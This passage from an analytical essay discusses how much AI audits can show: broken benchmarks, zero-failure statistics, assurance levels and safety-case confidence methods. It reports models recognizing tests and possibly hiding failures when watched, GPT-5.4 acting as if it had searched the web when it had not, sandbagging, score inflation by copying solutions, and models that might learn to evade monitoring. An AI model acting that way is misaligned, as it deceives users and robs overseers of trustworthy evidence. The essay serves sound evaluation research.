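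Errors can also inflate scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' past changes. An inflated score is safer than a deflated one when the test measures a dangerous capability, because it leads to too much caution, but it is more dangerous when the test measures good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

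Broken tasks are easy to find by sampling the tasks instead of the model's answers. If 30 per cent are broken, an expert who checks ten at random has a 97 per cent chance of picking at least one broken task. But the expert still has to recognize the error, and FrontierMath had already been through expert review.

Models that recognize tests are a harder problem. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether complete transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. For transcripts from simulated deployment, the rates were much closer to that for real conversations.

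If a model behaved well whenever it recognized a test, only the runs it did not recognize as tests would give the auditor any evidence about its failure rate. At a recognition rate of 98.9 per cent, 1,000 clean runs would include only 11 such runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 24 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. At a recognition rate of 100 per cent, the test could not detect any failures.

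That is probably too pessimistic for GPT-5.2. The model could identify tests when asked, but this doesn't show that it considered whether it was being tested while working, or changed its behaviour as a result. In evaluations of its alignment, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of runs, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. If it hid its failures only in those runs, 1,000 clean runs would still count as at least 732, giving an upper limit of about 0.4 per cent on the failure rate. A model might also recognize a test without stating it, so the true effect could lie anywhere between these cases.

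Even a realistic simulation can give a wrong forecast for reasons unrelated to sample size. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of this behaviour per 100,000 conversations, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. Simulating more conversations in the same environment would have made the forecast more precise without correcting that error.

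### What the higher assurance levels buy

On the illustrative scale, going from AAL-1 to AAL-4 takes less than four times as many runs. The extra runs account for a small part of the difference in cost between a few weeks' testing and permanent oversight. If the higher levels are worth their cost, it must be mainly because they lower q. The table groups some of the types of access and methods that Brundage and colleagues describe by how they affect the formula.

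| Access or method | Level at which it starts | Effect on detection risk |
|---|---|---|
| More queries through the ordinary interface | AAL-1 | Raises n |
| Turning off the safety filters | AAL-1 | Lowers q, because filters can no longer hide what the model can do |
| Re-running a sample of internal evaluations | AAL-2 | Catches false reporting, but leaves the test's own q unchanged |
| Long, targeted attempts to make the model fail | AAL-2 | Lowers q for behaviour that standard prompts don't bring out |
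| Looking inside the model for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) | AAL-2 | Lowers q for models that hide their abilities |
| Statistical signatures of the model | AAL-2 | Lowers q, by confirming that the tested model is the one in use |
| Access to training data | AAL-2 in part, AAL-3 in full | Lowers q, by showing whether the model had already seen the test |
| Continuous monitoring of models in use | AAL-2 to a limited degree, AAL-3 extensively | Raises n, and lowers q because the model is doing real work |
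| Several audit teams with nothing in common | AAL-4 | Lowers q if their tests have different blind spots |

Only the first entry depends purely on sample size. An AAL-1 auditor could run a model a million times and still be testing the wrong version, whereas an AAL-2 auditor could rule that out with a signature check that takes a small fraction of the runs.

Monitoring seems the most valuable addition, because it doesn't depend on anyone writing a convincing test. METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving, since this suggests that the monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. METR would worry more if future models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks that outsiders cannot settle whether this has happened by testing a model before release, and would need deep access to the developer's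 internal systems.

A second team adds little if it shares the first team's blind spot, for example because both use exam-style prompts that the model recognizes.

Auditors could try to measure q using planted failures. The developer, or another team, would train copies of the model to misbehave in known ways, and the auditors would have to find the problem without being told what it was. The zero-failure formula then applies to the auditors' misses. If they found all 20 planted failures, q could still be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Showing at the same confidence that q was below 5 per cent would take 59 planted failures without a miss, and below 1 per cent would take 299. Planted failures may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training, so the test could make q look lower than it is.

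## Whether such numbers mean anything for safety claims

Most of the figures so far describe what a company did or how its model behaved in a set of tests, but people who rely on an audit usually want to know whether the model is safe. An auditor can be almost certain about the company's conduct and still know little about the model's safety.

### Following the framework and being safe

Suppose an auditor is 95 per cent sure that a developer followed its safety framework when it released a model. The chance that the model is safe enough also depends on how well the framework works:

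P(safe) = P(safe | followed) × P(followed) + P(safe | not followed) × P(not followed)

An auditor might be 95 per cent sure that a company complied with its safety framework when it released a model. If models released under the framework have a 60 per cent chance of being safe, and models released in breach of it have a 40 per cent chance, this model's chance is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 59 per cent. More audit work might make the auditor 99 per cent sure, but the model's chance of being safe would rise only to 59.8 per cent. If nobody knows how well the framework works, the auditor's 95 per cent is compatible with any chance of safety from zero to 100 per cent.

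The 60 per cent might come from the record of earlier models. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for this. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody had a view of it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten safe releases, that is 11/12, or 92 per cent. But ten major releases would take a developer more than three years, and someone would have to establish that all ten were safe. The formula also assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful if it can do more than they could.

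Older industries have the same difficulty. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends stricter practices for more critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that the standard's users still did not agree on what they could claim about a system's reliability after following those practices.

Critics doubt that an auditor can produce a meaningful number for the worst harms by assessing safety directly. Together, they argue that a catastrophe has to be very unlikely before the risk is acceptable, and that testing can't show that a failure is so rare. The safety claim must therefore depend on other evidence, such as expert judgement, which nobody has a proven way of turning into a probability. Any calculation may also contain a mistake, and the chance of that can be much larger than the calculated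 risk. If the auditor publishes a figure anyway, people may feel safer without knowing any more about the risk.

### Testing for very rare failures

The best-known requirement for critical systems on airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure.

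Littlewood and Strigini asked how much testing could support a claim like this. They assumed that the system fails at a constant rate and that the tester starts with no opinion about what the rate is. If the system has run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is then:

T ÷ (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 without failure, a 9 per cent chance of running another 10,000, and about a one-in-1,000 chance of running another million. The tester would have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, before the system had an even chance of running another billion. The rule of three gives a similar figure of three billion failure-free hours to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour.

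A tester can reach a stronger conclusion by starting with a stronger belief in the system's reliability. But Littlewood and Strigini showed that someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, and can test for only 1,000 hours, essentially has to believe in the million-hour figure before testing.

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000. Backup programs don't solve the problem, because engineers would have to show that the programs rarely fail together, which takes just as much testing.

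Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the expected time to the next failure was 289 units after testers fixed 40 faults and 1,054 units after they fixed 130. Reliability improved less than fourfold, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later fixes help less. An AI developer that blocks each trick users find for getting harmful answers could well see the same pattern.

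AI developers can run many tests at once, so the problem is less severe for them. A service that handles a million conversations a day could show within three days that a failure occurs in fewer than one conversation in a million, provided it saw no failures and could have recognized one. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about eight years. Littlewood and Strigini agreed in a 2011 article that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible. They thought this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and scoring were trustworthy, which is the limit that blind tests set.

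They also denied having proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. The critics are therefore right about catastrophes that must not happen even once in billions of uses, but their point is much weaker against a claim that a model wrongly answers fewer than one in 1,000 harmful requests.

### Turning other evidence into a number

Engineers often present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Several researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence such an argument deserves. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 of these methods for NASA and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. The other three lacked a suitable worked example to adapt.

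In one of their counterexamples, a system is supposed to be safe because its engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. The argument works only if the list is complete. Yet when confidence that the list is complete drops from 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the confidence the method calculates for the system's safety drops only from 90 per cent to 86 per cent. An AI developer using this method could test for two dangers and be fairly confident that its model was safe, even if it was almost certain that it had overlooked others.

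Methods that take averages have a different weakness, which is that a high average can hide low confidence in one safeguard. If a safety case covers 20 threats, and the assessor has 99 per cent confidence in the safeguards against 19 of them but only 10 per cent in the safeguard against biological weapons, the average is still about 95 per cent. The result can also depend on how the author divides the argument. Two claims held with 95 and 50 per cent confidence average 72.5 per cent. If the author splits the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95 per cent, the average rises to 91 per cent without any new evidence.

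Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that the methods that fail in extreme cases still work in ordinary ones. The only evidence in most proposals was an example with a plausible answer. The main exceptions were an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that one method would make assessments more accurate. Neither study compared the calculated confidence with how safe real systems turned out to be.

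### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated risk is reliable only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when the calculated risk is tiny. In words, their formula is:

risk = P(sound) × P(harm | sound) + P(flawed) × P(harm | flawed)

Suppose a developer calculates that releasing a model carries a one-in-ten-million chance of a catastrophic attack. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the calculation has a serious flaw and that, if it does, the risk is one in 1,000. The total risk is then 0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about one in 100,000, which is a hundred times the developer's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Extra safeguards that halved the calculated risk would therefore barely change the total, but a second, independent analysis might change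 it substantially.

Ord and colleagues had reasons to think flaws are common enough to matter. One estimate suggested that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though they know lives depend on the arithmetic.

The same problem arose in the debate over whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a dangerous black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It is hard to believe anyone could be that sure they had made no mistake.

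This objection applies mainly to very small risks. If an auditor puts the posterior risk of a false compliance claim at 9 per cent, a one-in-1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong changes the figure by less than 0.1 percentage points. But for a claim that a model will almost never cause a catastrophe, the chance that the argument is flawed probably matters more than anything in the calculation.

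### Comfort instead of knowledge

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made a broader criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors often check an organization's control systems instead of its work, and that organizations then reshape themselves to be easy to audit. An audit can then reassure people without adding to their knowledge. For example, an AI developer might replace an open-ended discussion of a model's dangers with 40 signed forms. The auditor could then be more confident that the company had followed its procedures, while its staff understood the model less well.

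Graydon and Holloway repeat a warning that decision-makers may trust numbers that are "superficially plausible nonsense" because they look rigorous. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Its engineers were seriously worried about how the seals would behave in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

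But words may give false comfort too. A reader who sees "high assurance" may relax as much as one who sees "95 per cent", and has a less specific claim to question. Power's criticism is therefore a better argument against audits that examine only paperwork than against numbers.

### Why defenders want numbers anyway

The defenders mainly reply that people act on probabilities whether or not they state them. Suppose delaying a release would cost a company $10 million but avoid a possible $10 billion disaster. On those figures alone, releasing now makes sense only if the chance of the disaster is below one in 1,000. A manager who calls the risk "low" and goes ahead is acting as if it is below that level, but has given no figure that others could challenge.

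Vague words can also conceal disagreement. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American decision-makers were told it had a "fair chance" of success but understood the phrase differently, which Bloomfield and Rushby say contributed to its failure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people often have to use probabilities based on expert judgement, though these are imprecise and disputed, because doing nothing is also a choice with risks.

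Littlewood and Strigini are among the defenders, although critics often cite their work. They consider it "a benefit, not a defect" when a calculation reveals weak grounds for confidence. They were unhappy that some people had used arguments like theirs to defend certifying aircraft software without evidence that it met the numerical target. If testing can't support a claim, they would rather regulators openly set a less demanding requirement or keep the system out of use.

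Nuclear engineers have the longest experience of putting numbers on rare disasters. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they start with an event such as a broken pipe and estimate the chance that each safety system then fails. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and each of two cooling pumps has a one-in-100 chance of failing when needed. If the pumps fail independently, the plant loses cooling about once in ten million years. If the pumps share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, the plant loses cooling about once in 900,000 years, and the power supply accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the risk. A second power supply would therefore help much more than better pumps, even if each pump were twice as likely to fail.

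The method has given useful warnings. The 1975 American Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks and operator errors were important sources of risk, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island four years later. But engineers have failure records for pumps and pipes, while AI auditors have hardly any base rates. Nuclear regulators also have trouble with software. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B about 20 years earlier. They found this discouraging because the ability to check such claims had not improved to match.

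Conservative Bayesian methods are designed to limit claims to what the evidence supports. Suppose an assessor can justify 99 per cent confidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, but knows nothing about how often it fails if that claim is false. The assessor then assumes the worst for the remaining 1 per cent. Before the system enters use, the worst possibility is that it always fails, so the worst-case chance of failure on the first use is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1 per cent. After 100 uses without a failure, the system cannot be one that always fails, and the worst-case chance of failure on the next use drops to about one in 7,300.

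Strigini (2025) recommends a backup claim in case the main one is wrong. If the assessor can also show with certainty that the system fails no more than once in 100 uses, the chance of failure on the first use is at most about one in 5,000. The backup protects people during the early uses but hardly matters after 100 uses without a failure. This is a good reason for AI developers to limit what a model can do even if their tests suggest it is harmless.

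These results assume that the chance of failure stays the same. It could change whenever an AI developer updates its model or users discover a new trick. Someone also has to justify the original 99 per cent, which the method can't do.

### Confidence in AI safety cases

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put numbers on part of a safety case for a model that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Part of the argument is that the developer would detect a new kind of attack, which nobody can test for in advance, and take the model offline within seven days. This allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case, and one to shut the model down.

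For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed confidence of 60, 90 and 80 per cent in these three steps. They also needed four more figures for whether the evidence was relevant and the steps were sufficient. Multiplying all seven gave 20 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero. For 95 per cent confidence, each of the seven figures would have to be about 99.3 per cent. The seven-day claim is also only a small part of the full safety case. They doubted that a developer could reach such high confidence in practice.

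Part of the problem is that the method treats each claim as independent and necessary, so a more thorough argument with more steps usually gets a lower score. Bloomfield and Rushby, who had proposed both calculations, no longer recommend them for general use. In their new method, the assessor can average confidence across parts of an argument that deal with separate concerns. When parts deal with the same concern in different ways, as testing and code analysis might, combining them can raise confidence.

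They also require reviewers to check that the argument is logically sound and to deal with any serious objections before anyone calculates a number. This is their answer to Graydon and Holloway. An argument with 0.01 per cent confidence in its list of hazards would fail the first check, so nobody would calculate the 86 per cent figure. If confidence in the list were 85 per cent, the new method would multiply this by the 90 per cent confidence in the rest of the argument, giving 76.5 per cent.

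This answer deals with the absurd cases, but it leaves reviewers to decide how sure they must be before they accept a claim as true. Avoiding known counterexamples also doesn't show that the new method's figures are accurate. The method can't do much for the seven-day claim either, because if all three steps are necessary, confidence in the whole can't exceed the 60 per cent for the weakest step. The developer might learn more by running unannounced drills and timing the whole response, since a quick shutdown could make up for slow detection.

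Barrett and colleagues obtained their probabilities by having language models role-play a panel of experts and estimate how likely various objections were to hold. The estimated chance that cyber risks would outpace monitoring was 71 per cent, and the estimated chance that an AI model would scheme to get around its training was 19 per cent. Over ten runs, the estimates typically varied by only four to seven percentage points. Barrett and colleagues see this consistency as an advantage, but models that shared an error would also give consistent estimates.

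They also suggest stating a limit on risk in the claim itself. Instead of claiming that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, a developer could claim that the chance of misuse causing more than a certain amount of damage is below a stated percentage. Critics could then dispute the amount, the percentage or the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly advise that if the real aim is to establish a probability, the argument itself should include and justify it.

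Many practitioners remain unconvinced by numerical confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby report that participants in surveys and interviews showed little enthusiasm for quantitative methods. Diemert, Shortt and Weber's *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) lists obstacles that include a lack of guidance and the question of whether to trust the confidence figure itself. Looking for objections may be more valuable than the number. Barrett and colleagues describe an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system, partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

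### Four ways to report the same conclusion

Suppose a developer claims that its public chatbot doesn't give people usable instructions for making nerve agents. An auditor sends 3,000 varied requests and gets no harmful answers. All the requests are single messages in English, and the auditor doesn't know whether the model recognized them as tests. The auditor could report the result in several ways:

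| Form | What the report would say |
|---|---|
| Single number | We are 80 per cent confident that the safeguards work. |
| Verbal grade | We have moderate assurance that the safeguards work. |
| List of untested assumptions | We found no failures in 3,000 requests. We did not test other languages or long conversations, or whether the model recognized the tests. |
| Range with conditions | If real requests resemble ours and our scoring was correct, the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. We put the chance that these conditions hold at 70 to 90 per cent. This conclusion lapses if the model or its filters change. |

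A single figure of 80 per cent confidence that the safeguards work is easy to compare with figures in other reports, but readers can't tell from it whether "work" means that the safeguards never fail or only that they rarely do. The developer also can't tell from it how to reduce the remaining 20 per cent of doubt, which could come from too few tests or from the wrong kind.

The verbal grade has the same faults and is harder to check. If the safeguards failed in a tenth of the cases where auditors gave "moderate assurance", nobody could say whether the auditors had been too confident. But the grade doesn't suggest more precision than the auditor has, and it suits simple rules, such as a hospital's policy of buying only systems with a certain grade.

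The list is the most useful form for someone with a particular concern. A company with mostly Spanish-speaking customers would see at once that the tests didn't cover Spanish. But the list doesn't show which gaps matter most, and a careful auditor may produce a longer, more worrying list than a careless one. Counting the items wouldn't help, because an auditor could list "other languages" as one gap or as 50. Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether answering an objection should make people more confident than they were before anyone raised it.

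An insurer that treats the 95 per cent as a probability can use the range to calculate that the failure rate has at least a 67 to 86 per cent chance of being below 0.1 per cent, depending on how likely the conditions are to hold. The 70 to 90 per cent is still the auditor's judgement, and the developer might quote only the 0.1 per cent in its advertising. But another expert could argue for a range of 40 to 60 per cent and explain why. The expiry condition follows a recommendation by Brundage and colleagues that audit findings lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold.

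This conclusion is best reported with both the range and the list, because the list shows why the chance that the conditions hold isn't higher. If the developer paid for tests in Spanish and Mandarin, the auditor could shorten the list and perhaps raise the 70 per cent, but the verbal grade would probably still be "moderate".
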